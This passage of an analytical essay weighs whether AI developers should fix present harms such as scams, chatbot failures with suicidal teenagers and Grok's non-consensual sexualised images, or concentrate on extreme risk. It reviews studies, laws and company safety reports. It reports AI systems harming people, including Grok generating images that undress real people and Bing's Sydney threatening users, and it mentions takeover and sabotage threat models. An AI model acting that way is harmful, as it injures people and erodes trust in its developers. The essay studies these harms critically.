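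The evidence for some present harms is also weak. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes harms that develop through repeated use, recurring decisions and feedback between systems, without any single event that clearly breaks a requirement, so a list of incidents would miss many of them.

### Small harms that add up to a catastrophe

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that such harms could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. Most writing on the subject assumes what she calls the decisive hypothesis, that the catastrophe would be an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence seizing control. Under her accumulative hypothesis, many less severe disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. She compares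 this to climate change, which results from many individually minor emissions.

Her example is set in 2040. Fabricated media have made rational public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. A healthier society might have recovered from the blackout, but in this one, financial markets that AI had already made unstable collapse, people who distrust every source of information riot, and governments busy with their own crises can't coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

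Kasirzadeh considers two objections. The first is that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. The second is that the process is too complex to predict, which she takes as a reason to build systems to monitor it. She leaves open how to tell when the damage is nearing a critical threshold and how to estimate the probability of the whole process, so her scenario shows that such a path is possible without showing that it is likely.

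Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that all the feedback in Kasirzadeh's scenario makes things worse. He argues that real people notice what a technology is doing to them, organise and push back. The objection is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose diagram of the process includes partial recoveries and who argues that society's ability to correct itself shrinks as the damage mounts. Jedlička's alternative is not very reassuring either, since he thinks the pushback could itself bring major social conflict.

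A simple model, with invented numbers, shows what the two disagree about. Let *D* be the damage a society is carrying, *h* the new damage each year and *r* the share of existing damage that it repairs each year:

*D*(next year) = (1 − *r*) × *D*(this year) + *h*.

If a society suffers new harm *h* each year and repairs a share *r* of its accumulated damage, the damage eventually settles at *h*/*r*. Suppose society collapses when the damage reaches 100, and *h* is 10. With *r* at 20%, the damage settles at 50 and society survives. If AI then weakens courts, journalism and public trust until *r* falls to 5%, the damage rises toward 200 and passes 100 in the eighth year, even though *h* is still 10. Kasirzadeh fears that *r* will fall, while Jedlička expects people to raise it again. Either way, harms that damage a society's ability to repair itself deserve more concern than other harms of the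 same size.

Some related work treats slow damage as dangerous. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) argues that declining shared prosperity and impaired learning could polarise societies and lead to the kind of breakdown Kasirzadeh describes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) cites her hypothesis in its account of existential risk from incremental change. It also quotes an older warning by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that a slow decline may still depend on early choices.

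The rule's defender can reply that an irreversible collapse is as bad as a takeover, so preventing one is part of the long-term goal, and the rule's third ground already allows the work. If so, accumulation is no reason to fix present harms for their own sake. But the third ground would then allow projects on misinformation or job losses that Clymer's plan would have left aside, and Kasirzadeh wants researchers to give such risks as much attention as superintelligence. The baseline doesn't address accumulation, since every system could meet its own minimum while the total damage kept rising.

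One company has limited influence over the total damage. In the model, a developer responsible for a tenth of the new damage could eliminate its entire share and lower the final level only from 200 to 180. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recommends long-term monitoring for widespread harms that build slowly and leave a long time to intervene. Monitoring seems a more realistic first demand on a developer than trying to fix every contributing harm.

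### Judging each project on its merits

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that AI safety covers every harm from AI, and they defend this view partly by asking how people would choose projects under it. In their Safe Scenario, people rank projects purely by how much harm each is likely to prevent. In their Catastrophic Scenario, people rank projects by how much each reduces catastrophic harm from future systems, so work on present harms automatically ranks lower. The restrictive rule resembles the Catastrophic Scenario with a baseline added.

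Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect the Catastrophic Scenario to prevent less harm. Ordinary and catastrophic harms often have the same cause. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training data. People who study one kind of harm may learn something about the other. The narrower approach also favours researchers who already accept its premise. Two teams could run similar experiments on today's models, and only the team that worries about future catastrophe would explain how its results might apply to it. A company could also talk about catastrophic safety while resisting effective regulation. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want AI labs to stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

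Those who favour judging on merit acknowledge that it doesn't rule out Clymer's default, since catastrophic risk would still come first if work on it prevented more harm. They suspect it wouldn't but offer no estimate, and the break-even calculation could come out either way. A defender of the default can add that it saves managers from comparing every proposal from scratch, and that a research field can cover all harms while one company specialises.

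Their complaint about the burden of proof is harder to answer. Under the restrictive rule, the engineer with the scam project has to justify it on one of the three grounds, while a colleague with a preparation project doesn't have to show that it will work. A fair default would require evidence from both. The baseline doesn't help the engineer, because her project goes beyond it.

### Does extreme risk distract from present harm?

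Critics also argue that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from people AI is hurting now. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, lists this argument among the sceptics' reasons. Müller and Spielkamp think the long-term focus suits companies because it concerns risks that don't threaten their current business. They looked at job advertisements from Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 August 2025 and found fewer research openings on societal impacts than on speculative scenarios. This evidence covers only one day's vacancies, and their one example of a societal-impacts job was a manager for environmental and supply-chain responsibility.

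Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the claim into steps. Talk of existential risk supposedly increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer the discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. These effects supposedly distract from present harms. The paper finds no evidence that such talk caused the rise in investment. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply, and new money could pay for work on both kinds of risk. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme AI risk.)

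#### What headlines do to public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on public opinion. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in all: 3,000 Americans in Study 1, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in Study 2, and 4,800 Americans in Study 3. They preregistered each study, recording their hypotheses beforehand.

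Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about existential risks, another about immediate harms and another about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

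The table shows the effect of the existential headlines. An adjusted *p*-value accounts for the number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually want it below 0.05 before they treat an effect as real.

| Rating | Earlier result (adjusted *p*) | Study 3 (adjusted *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks, 1–5 | +0.28 in Study 1 (below 0.01) | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms, 1–5 | +0.18 in Study 1 (below 0.01) | +0.12 (0.22) |
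| Likelihood of immediate harms, 1–10 | +0.36 in Study 2 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harms, 1–10 | −0.42 in Study 2 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The only possible sign of distraction is the fall in perceived impact in Study 2, and the larger Study 3 didn't reproduce it. Participants in every group in Study 3 also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

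This is good evidence against the claim that frightening headlines make people care less about bias or misinformation, at least right after reading them. It is much weaker evidence about companies, because an engineer who spends a year on takeover risk can't spend that year on scams, whereas a person can worry more about one danger without worrying less about another. Within a fixed budget, some "distraction" is unavoidable, and the dispute is over whether the trade is worthwhile. The experiments also didn't measure whether fear of extreme risk makes managers enlarge the whole safety budget, which could leave present harms with more staff than before.

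#### Which messages move people to act

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) want governments to reduce AI risks, including extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they asked which messages would get people to demand this. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages on six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

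Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last. People had to choose between messages, which separates the messages well but measures only their relative appeal. Nobody had to sign a petition or ring a politician. In focus groups, people cared about jobs but rarely connected the threat to jobs with political action.

The result gives some support to the argument about mandates, because a company that took its priorities from these respondents would not start with extinction. But knowing which messages persuade people doesn't settle how a company should spend its money, and Trippenbach and colleagues also cite polls in which about 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI. They conclude instead that concern about present harms could build support for policies against extreme ones. If they are right, the two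 causes can help each other politically even though they compete for engineers.

### Two research fields with little contact

Competition for engineers matters less if the same work serves both causes, and research papers give some idea of how often it could. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 1,775 papers from AI ethics, which deals largely with present harms, with 1,780 from AI safety. The ethics papers came from the field's two main conferences. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so its papers came from an existing collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

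A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engaged with the other field's positions and on how far it brought the two fields' concerns together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treated scores below 3 as low and found that 95.4% of papers were low on both. Of the other 163 papers, 72 set the two fields' concerns side by side without much engagement, 59 engaged with the other field and tried to connect the two, and 32 confronted the other field. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational.

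The researchers checked 272 papers themselves. Agreement was modest at first, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure that corrects for chance agreement) of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for bringing concerns together. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the higher figures aren't an independent check.

The 95.4% figure is also easy to overinterpret. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but they count any paper that never mentions the other field as disengaged. Someone testing whether an image classifier works in bad weather may have no reason to discuss extinction or discrimination. Still, Roytburg and Miller confirmed that the fields are separate using a different method. They analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within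 ethics.

Despite the lack of contact, the two fields share many problems. Both study models whose reasoning nobody can follow, misleading benchmarks, systems that fail when conditions change, and malicious use, and both look for ways to learn people's values and build them into AI. Work on these problems could often qualify under the rule's third ground, which supports Casper's view that the two kinds of work are hard to separate. Separate teams may also miss conflicts between their safeguards. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that methods for reducing toxic speech have biased models against marginalised groups.

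Other problems appear almost only in the ethics papers, such as the lack of any way to challenge an automated decision, software that manages workers, and the collection of data without consent. Shared methods give a developer little reason to work on these problems. Under the restrictive rule, a developer would do only the work the baseline guarantees, unless business or safety culture gave it a reason to do more.

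## Bringing deployed systems to a safe baseline

How well the restrictive rule protects people depends mostly on where the developer sets the baseline. A low baseline would give scam victims and people in crisis very little protection, but meeting a high one could use up the staff the rule is meant to reserve for extreme risk. Companies and outside testers already carry out most of the steps needed to set a baseline.

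### Why even Magma would start here

Magma, the imaginary company that cares only about extreme risk, would still have reasons to fix its products first. Only the company that runs a chatbot can change how it answers a suicidal teenager, whereas researchers at any university can study alignment. Some of the work is also compulsory, because several governments now have laws on these harms.

The first fixes tend to achieve a lot for little effort. In January 2026 the social network X sharply reduced the number of sexualised images from its chatbot Grok by limiting image-making to paying users. OpenAI had to do more, but it didn't need a research breakthrough either. It worked with more than 170 clinicians to update ChatGPT's default model in October 2025, and estimated that the update cut answers falling short of its standards on suicide and self-harm by 65%.

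Magma will also need people to believe it later, when it makes a safety case for a very capable system using evidence that few outsiders can check. People will judge that case partly by whether the company's simpler claims held up, such as whether a parental alert arrives when the company said it would. This is imperfect evidence, since a company could have excellent alignment researchers and a careless product team. But a developer that asks for trust because it is more careful than its rivals is likely to lose that trust if it repeatedly fails in this way.

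### How much evidence of benefit is enough

William Saunders's *Principles for the AGI Race* offers a more general principle. Saunders, who worked on OpenAI's alignment and superalignment teams for three years before resigning, argues that people should not take actions that "impose significant risks to others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit". He says the developer's case should count the costs to the rest of society, examine costs as rigorously as benefits, and go to independent reviewers. It should also leave a wide margin for error. He considers benefits of 1.1 times the costs too small, though 10 times might be enough if the developer is confident that its estimates aren't wrong by a factor of 10.

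One reader replied that a tenfold margin would cripple many responsible developers. Suppose an American project has an 8% chance of causing an AI takeover, and a more reckless Chinese project would have a 50% chance. Going ahead with the American project would avert about six times as much risk as it created, but the tenfold margin would still forbid it. Another reader preferred to ask how many well-informed people without a conflict of interest had agreed to the decision. Saunders then withdrew the tenfold margin for risks of human extinction and suggested requiring something closer to a 95% chance that the action does more good than harm, after allowing for the developer's own bias.

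Saunders was writing about possible disasters, and he expects the same analysis to favour most existing systems because they can't do damage on that scale. ChatGPT as a whole would probably pass even the tenfold test, since it is useful to hundreds of millions of people. However, a developer can also apply the test to a single feature or a known flaw. A feature that lets strangers undress someone in a photograph does harm with almost no benefit, even if the same chatbot also helps people with homework.

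Under this approach, a developer should make the first fixes whether the margin is 1.1 or 10, so the dispute about strictness hardly affects them. It matters for later fixes, when reducing harm further means refusing more legitimate requests or alerting parents about teenagers who are fine.

### The steps

A developer begins by listing the ways its product can hurt people, including people who never use it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company writes detailed guides to each kind of sensitive conversation, including which answers it wants and doesn't want, and asks outside experts to review them. The list has to grow with the product. For example, adding photo editing to a text-only chatbot could let users make fake nudes.

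Severity and exposure come next. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* sets out a grid with five levels of consequence and five of likelihood. (The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, an American group that advises families on technology.) A limited harm that testers fully expect is only a moderate risk, while a severe harm is an unacceptable risk even if infrequent. The institute doesn't average its scores, because an average could hide a life-or-death failure behind good results elsewhere. It also gives more weight to products with millions of young users and to features that families can't turn off.

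A simple formula connects these quantities. The number of people whom a flaw seriously harms each week is roughly

*H* = *N* × *p* × *f* × *s*,

where *N* is the number of weekly users, *p* the share of them in the dangerous situation, *f* the chance that the system fails such a person, and *s* the chance that a failure leads to serious harm. A developer that decides how large *H* may be can work out the highest tolerable failure rate, *f* = *H* / (*N* × *p* × *s*). In practice *s* is usually unknown, so people set *f* by judgement. The institute currently asks products to detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures. It based that threshold on clinical guidance and expert advice, and it accepts some false alarms because a miss can be fatal.

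The developer then adds safeguards until the system meets the rate. The developer can retrain the model, send risky conversations to a safer model, show a crisis hotline, alert a parent or remove the feature. Before release, staff test the system mostly on hard cases, because ordinary conversations contain too few emergencies to measure how well the system handles them. After release, they monitor real use. When something goes wrong, somebody needs the authority to restrict the feature that day, and staff should add the failure to their tests.

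### A tiny share of a very large number

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's post gives no user count, but the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts it at more than 800 million a week. At that count, 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week.

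The figure estimates how many people may be in danger, and it doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed them or caused their distress. It is also uncertain, because when a condition is rare, even a low rate of false positives can greatly inflate the count. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the 1.2 million people and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. It would flag 1.08 million people correctly and about 800,000 by mistake. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

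OpenAI also scored its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The updated GPT-5 model met the company's standards in 91% of them, up from 77% for the previous version. Because the test used difficult conversations, the remaining 9% can't be applied to the 1.2 million people to estimate how many people in crisis ChatGPT fails each week.

That calculation is wrong, mainly because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad answers, and it says the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. An answer also has to meet several conditions to pass, so a failure can be fairly mild. And the error rates are per conversation, while the 1.2 million figure is a number of people, some of whom talk to ChatGPT many times a week.

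The overall failure rate depends heavily on the mix of cases, as an example with invented numbers shows. If one in 20 real crisis conversations is as hard as the test, and the model fails on 9% of those and 0.2% of the rest, it fails on 0.64% overall. With one conversation per person, that is about 7,700 people a week. If half are that hard, the rate is 4.6%, or about 55,000 people a week. OpenAI's post doesn't give the mix or the failure rate in real use, so nobody outside the company can say which estimate is closer.

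The tests are better evidence of improvement. Failures fell by 61%, from 23% to 9%, close to the 65% reduction OpenAI estimated for real traffic. Both figures rely on the company's own definition of a good answer. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found 52% fewer undesired answers on this subject. But they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time across the mental-health topics, so a tolerable failure rate of, say, 1% would be smaller than their disagreement about what counts as a failure.

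### Grok and the undressed photographs

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to alter photographs of real women and children by removing their clothes or putting them in sexual poses, and Grok's public account posted the results. Requests rose sharply after 31 December, when Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, shared a Grok-generated image of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from the account in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

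The reporters used one AI model to detect women and another to detect sexual content in 525,000 of these images, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 1.8 million of the full set, or 41%, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which studies online abuse, judged about 65% of a random sample of 20,000 to be sexualised, which implies just over three million in total. Its count should be higher because it included men and children. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated a total of more than 23,000. Chance alone gives a count of 101 a margin of error of about a fifth either way, so even a low estimate is at least in the high thousands.

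X restricted image generation to paying users on 8 January. The following week it said it would no longer let anyone prompt Grok's account for images of real people in revealing clothing, and that it had "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity. Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and the restrictions didn't cover Grok's app or website. In June, a *Wired* investigation found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still on Grok's site, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

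Saunders considers a patch on one behaviour, such as blocking fake images of people in bikinis but not leotards, weak evidence of safety. He would find such a patch unacceptable for a catastrophic risk, because the developer can't know how many similar problems remain. With fake images, a company can keep patching as new gaps appear, although people get hurt in the meantime.

The worst mistakes came before any of this. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports that X had published three annual assessments of its risks and that none of them considered Grok. One called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She also cites leaked internal documents suggesting that the team responsible for preventing major harms from Grok had two or three people for most of 2025. By one outside estimate, Grok had 83.5 million monthly users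 at the end of that year. The staffing figure depends on the leaks, but the omission of Grok from X's assessments is a matter of public record. A company that had listed the possible harms of an image editor would have found this one quickly.

### ChatGPT for Teens

ChatGPT for Teens is a harder case, because OpenAI had listed the main harms and built safeguards against them. The company announced it on 18 August 2026, with protections for accounts that belong, or seem to belong, to people aged 13 to 17. Parents who link their account to their child's can receive alerts about suicide, self-harm and, since September, eating disorders.

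The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, published that October, rated the product an "unacceptable risk". Testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. The table shows how ChatGPT answered those 201 prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

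| The answer included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

ChatGPT's main failure was in directing teenagers to outside help. It gave no crisis resource in more than a quarter of the cases that needed one. It fell below the institute's 95% threshold on suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, and eating disorders. But it generally didn't give dangerous instructions, and the clinicians thought much of its advice was sound.

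To check the alerts, testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent, and talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for five minutes to an hour. No parent received an alert. Four alerts arrived during longer tests, which ran for weeks. One came three hours after the first crisis-level message and another came three days after. The other two came after the launch, within an hour.

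#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI rejected the findings. It told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and it has since added this to its help pages. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "the bulk" of the testing may have ended too early. The institute checked and found that some of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours and others had not.

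The split matters, but the alerts were probably still unreliable. Suppose only six accounts had passed the three hours. If each had a 40% chance of triggering an alert, the chance that none of them would do so is under 5%. A three-hour delay that parents didn't know about is also a flaw in itself.

*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its own larger data showed more hotline resources reaching users under 18 during the period. That is compatible with the institute's results, because a higher total doesn't show that hotlines appear when a teenager needs them. After the launch, ChatGPT named a hotline far more often on prompts about drugs, and it offered a crisis resource on 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD where the psychiatrists saw no need for one.

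OpenAI has a better answer on age prediction. The institute complained that accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version, even after testers said they were 13. But it tested for seven days, and OpenAI says its system can take up to two weeks to predict an age. The institute also counts it as a broken control that teenagers can leave the study mode their parents have scheduled. OpenAI says this was a deliberate choice, so they disagree about what the feature is for, and testing can't settle that.

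The institute also acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the new settings may not explain the decline, and that it didn't measure how far its reviewers agreed with each other. Common Sense Media takes money from OpenAI and other companies it assesses, though that conflict would more likely lead to a lenient rating than a harsh one. As with OpenAI's own tests, "one in four" is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT fails real teenagers. The results do show that a company can introduce and announce a safeguard that works less well than parents would assume.

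### What the law now requires

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, which it defines broadly as systems that give humanlike answers and can meet a person's social needs over repeated conversations. Operators must publish and follow a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. When they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. They must also take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors. People injured by a violation can sue. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made, although that number won't include the cases they missed. New York has a similar law.

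The Take It Down Act, a 2025 US federal law, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' content must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The law therefore helps after someone has published an image, but it doesn't require makers of image generators to stop their systems from producing such images.

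The European Union has gone further. Three new prohibitions in its AI Act, on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that companies may not sell a system designed to make such material, or any system without reasonable safety measures against making it. The requirement for safety measures comes close to a legal baseline for image generators.

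Other European rules require transparency. Since August, chatbots have had to tell people that they are dealing with AI, and deepfakes have had to carry labels, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* notes that systems already on the market had until 2 December to add marks that software can detect. Labels do little to help a woman whose face appears in a deepfake. Vergnolle doubts that new prohibitions are the best answer while the EU fails to enforce its existing law, which already requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce their risks.

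These laws make part of the baseline compulsory and give it the outside authority that critics of self-appointed managers ask for. But they cover only the harms legislators have noticed, and none of these provisions sets a standard for scams or bad medical advice. They also rely on words such as "reasonable", so developers still have to decide for themselves what failure rates are acceptable.

### When to stop

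The biggest problem for the restrictive rule is that the baseline keeps moving. ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users by September 2026. If the share in crisis stayed at 0.15%, user growth alone raised the number of people in crisis from 1.2 million to 1.5 million. New abilities also add new harms, as Grok's image editing and the agent incidents of 2026 showed. Companies also learn to look for harms they used to overlook. In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance and other mental-health emergencies to the baseline tests for its future models.

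Whether this absorbs the budget depends on how quickly further improvements get harder. To keep the number of victims constant while its users increase eightfold, a company has to halve its failure rate three times. If each halving takes 10 person-years, the total is 30. If each takes twice as much work as the one before, the total is 70, and for a 64-fold increase in users it is 630, so the work grows roughly in step with the number of users. Revenue may grow as well, but experienced staff are scarce.

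A developer could choose among several rules for when to stop.

| Stop when | As users increase | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The failure rate is below a fixed level | The target stays the same | The number of victims grows |
| The number of victims is below a fixed level | The target gets stricter | The work may never end |
| Nobody's risk exceeds a fixed limit | The target stays the same | Small risks to many people still add up |
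| The next fix would do more good elsewhere | More fixes are worth making | It relies on estimates of extreme risk |
| The product matches the best competitor | The target depends on rivals | The whole industry may be careless |

The baseline is meant to be a minimum that holds whatever the company's other priorities, so it shouldn't depend on how each fix compares with other work the company could do. If it did, someone who thinks a person-year of preparation for long-run risks saves thousands of lives would stop making fixes almost at once. Comparing fixes with other work suits decisions about what to do above the baseline.

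A limit on each person's risk is the best starting point for severe harms. In the formula, a person in crisis faces a risk of *f* × *s*, regardless of the number of users. If the system fails 1% of such people and one failure in 1,000 leads to serious harm, each of them faces a risk of 1 in 100,000. The limit has to apply to the worst-served group, such as 13-year-olds, rather than the average user. Below the limit, the developer should still make any fix that costs very little, to reduce some of the small risks that add up.

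Safety staff also don't have to close every gap themselves, because the company can restrict a product that misses its limit until the problem is fixed. X partly did this when it made image generation a paid feature, and Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to do the same by keeping teenagers off ChatGPT. Restricting a product reduces sales instead of taking resources from preparation for extreme risk, and it gives the product team a strong reason to fund the repair. But restrictions can also hurt users. A teenager who loses access to ChatGPT may turn to a chatbot that gives worse advice, or may not seek help at all.

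Even a good limit needs regular review, because *f* and *s* can change when the model does. A developer could review it after a serious incident, before releasing a new ability, and whenever a product reaches a new group such as children. Saunders's demand for independent reviewers would help, because managers who want staff for other work have an interest in declaring the baseline met.

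## Present-day work that helps the business

If a chatbot already meets its baseline, the most obvious reason for an engineer to spend six months on scams is that the work would make money, since safer products win customers and avoid lawsuits. A safety-focused developer wants that money largely to buy the computing power that keeps it among the leading companies. A leading company can study the most capable models and has more influence over how governments and rivals handle them. If all of this holds, catching more scams this year makes a later catastrophe slightly less likely.

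### From a safer product to influence

Some safety work has clearly helped to sell products. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but it also made models far more helpful. Conversely, Microsoft's reputation suffered in 2023 when its new Bing chatbot produced an alter ego called Sydney that threatened users.

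Both examples involve people who used the product themselves. Scam victims are often not customers, so a better scam filter may attract few buyers unless banks or regulators ask for it.

Staying among the leaders has also become extremely expensive. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's share prospectus, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so the commitments equal about 12 years of revenue at that rate. Investors supply much of the money that revenue doesn't cover. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November and a further $26 billion privately.

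Suppose the scam filter raised Anthropic's revenue by 0.1%, or about $67 million a year. That is less than a hundredth of 1% of the computing commitments, so it would hardly affect who leads the industry. It could pay for 67 more safety researchers, at an assumed $1 million each, if the company chose to hire them and could find them. So the money from an ordinary project probably does more for safety if it goes into the safety budget than if it goes toward keeping the company at the frontier. Staying at the frontier is a stronger reason to prevent failures that could drive away a large share of customers.

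Being at the frontier makes some safety research possible. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 model. The work took six months, needed information from hundreds of people, and covered nine representative ways the model could contribute to a catastrophe. Staff ran into constraints in real deployments that hypothetical exercises had missed. Researchers without access to a leading company's model and systems could hardly have done this work.

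Influence over governments is a weaker link, because a company can use it to support or oppose safety rules. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, points out that Anthropic publicly opposed SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and later endorsed SB 53, which Lansing considers far weaker. After legislators amended SB 1047, Anthropic did tell the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Someone who thinks SB 1047 was a good bill could still reasonably wish that Anthropic had had less influence in the summer of 2024.

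### Bowman's frontier argument since 2024

In September 2024, Sam Bowman ranked staying near the frontier as perhaps the top priority. He was giving his own opinion, and said that most people at Anthropic would disagree with at least a few of his major points. He thought a company could fall too far behind to contribute much if it couldn't get enough computing power, botched a major training run or missed an important change in methods. But he ranked staying near the frontier this high only for a period of preparation, and only within safety limits that might be very demanding.

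Those limits have since loosened. Bowman had in mind rules like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, under which the company would pause if it couldn't show that it had reduced a model's risks enough. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced hard commitments with "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals, according to a news report that The Greek Courier (2026) reposted. The company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic now uses Bowman's frontier argument to relax the kind of limit he had attached to it.

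The period of preparation may also be ending, and the priority Bowman set for it doesn't necessarily carry over to the one that follows. In his scheme, the next period begins when AI can replace people in any remote job, including AI research. Anthropic already tells investors that its models do a growing share of its research. In 2024 Bowman thought the most serious dangers had not yet fully arisen, but by November 2025 he was warning that, without monitoring, current models could "do a lot of quite scary things."

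What it takes to stay at the frontier has changed too. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or getting AI to improve AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't do this. The revenue that keeps Anthropic near the front therefore also pays for the development that many safety researchers fear most. Nolan (2026) also reports, in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the newly public company is losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it.

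Bowman's basic point still holds, since a company with no frontier model couldn't have written the sabotage report. But Anthropic needs far less help to stay at the frontier than it did in 2024, so staying there is a poor reason to assign a safety engineer to a small commercial project.

### Would the product team pay anyway?

Karnofsky asks whether a company would make the same decision if it only wanted to sell its product. His question suggests a test. Before safety staff take on a project because it helps the business, they should ask the product team to fund it.

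Suppose the scam project costs $500,000. If banks would pay an extra $2 million for the improved product, the product team has good reason to fund the work, and safety staff who do it instead add little, because it would probably have been done anyway. If banks would pay only $200,000, the project loses money, so business benefit doesn't justify it. In both cases, business benefit alone gives no reason to use safety staff, and the same would be true of almost any project.

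There are exceptions, mostly because companies don't act as a single sensible investor. A product manager with annual targets may ignore a 2% chance of a $50 million judgment four years from now, even though the expected cost is $1 million. A scandal in one product may also hurt sales of all the others, so no single team has enough reason to prevent it. Pointing out the cost takes safety staff days rather than months, and can do a lot of good. The company can then charge the repair to the product's budget or pay for it centrally.

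Sometimes only the safety staff know how to do the work well, but it may still make sense for somebody else to do it. If nobody else can do a safety researcher's alignment work, the company should give the job of building a filter to a product engineer, even if the engineer would need six months and the researcher only three. The researcher could spend a week advising.

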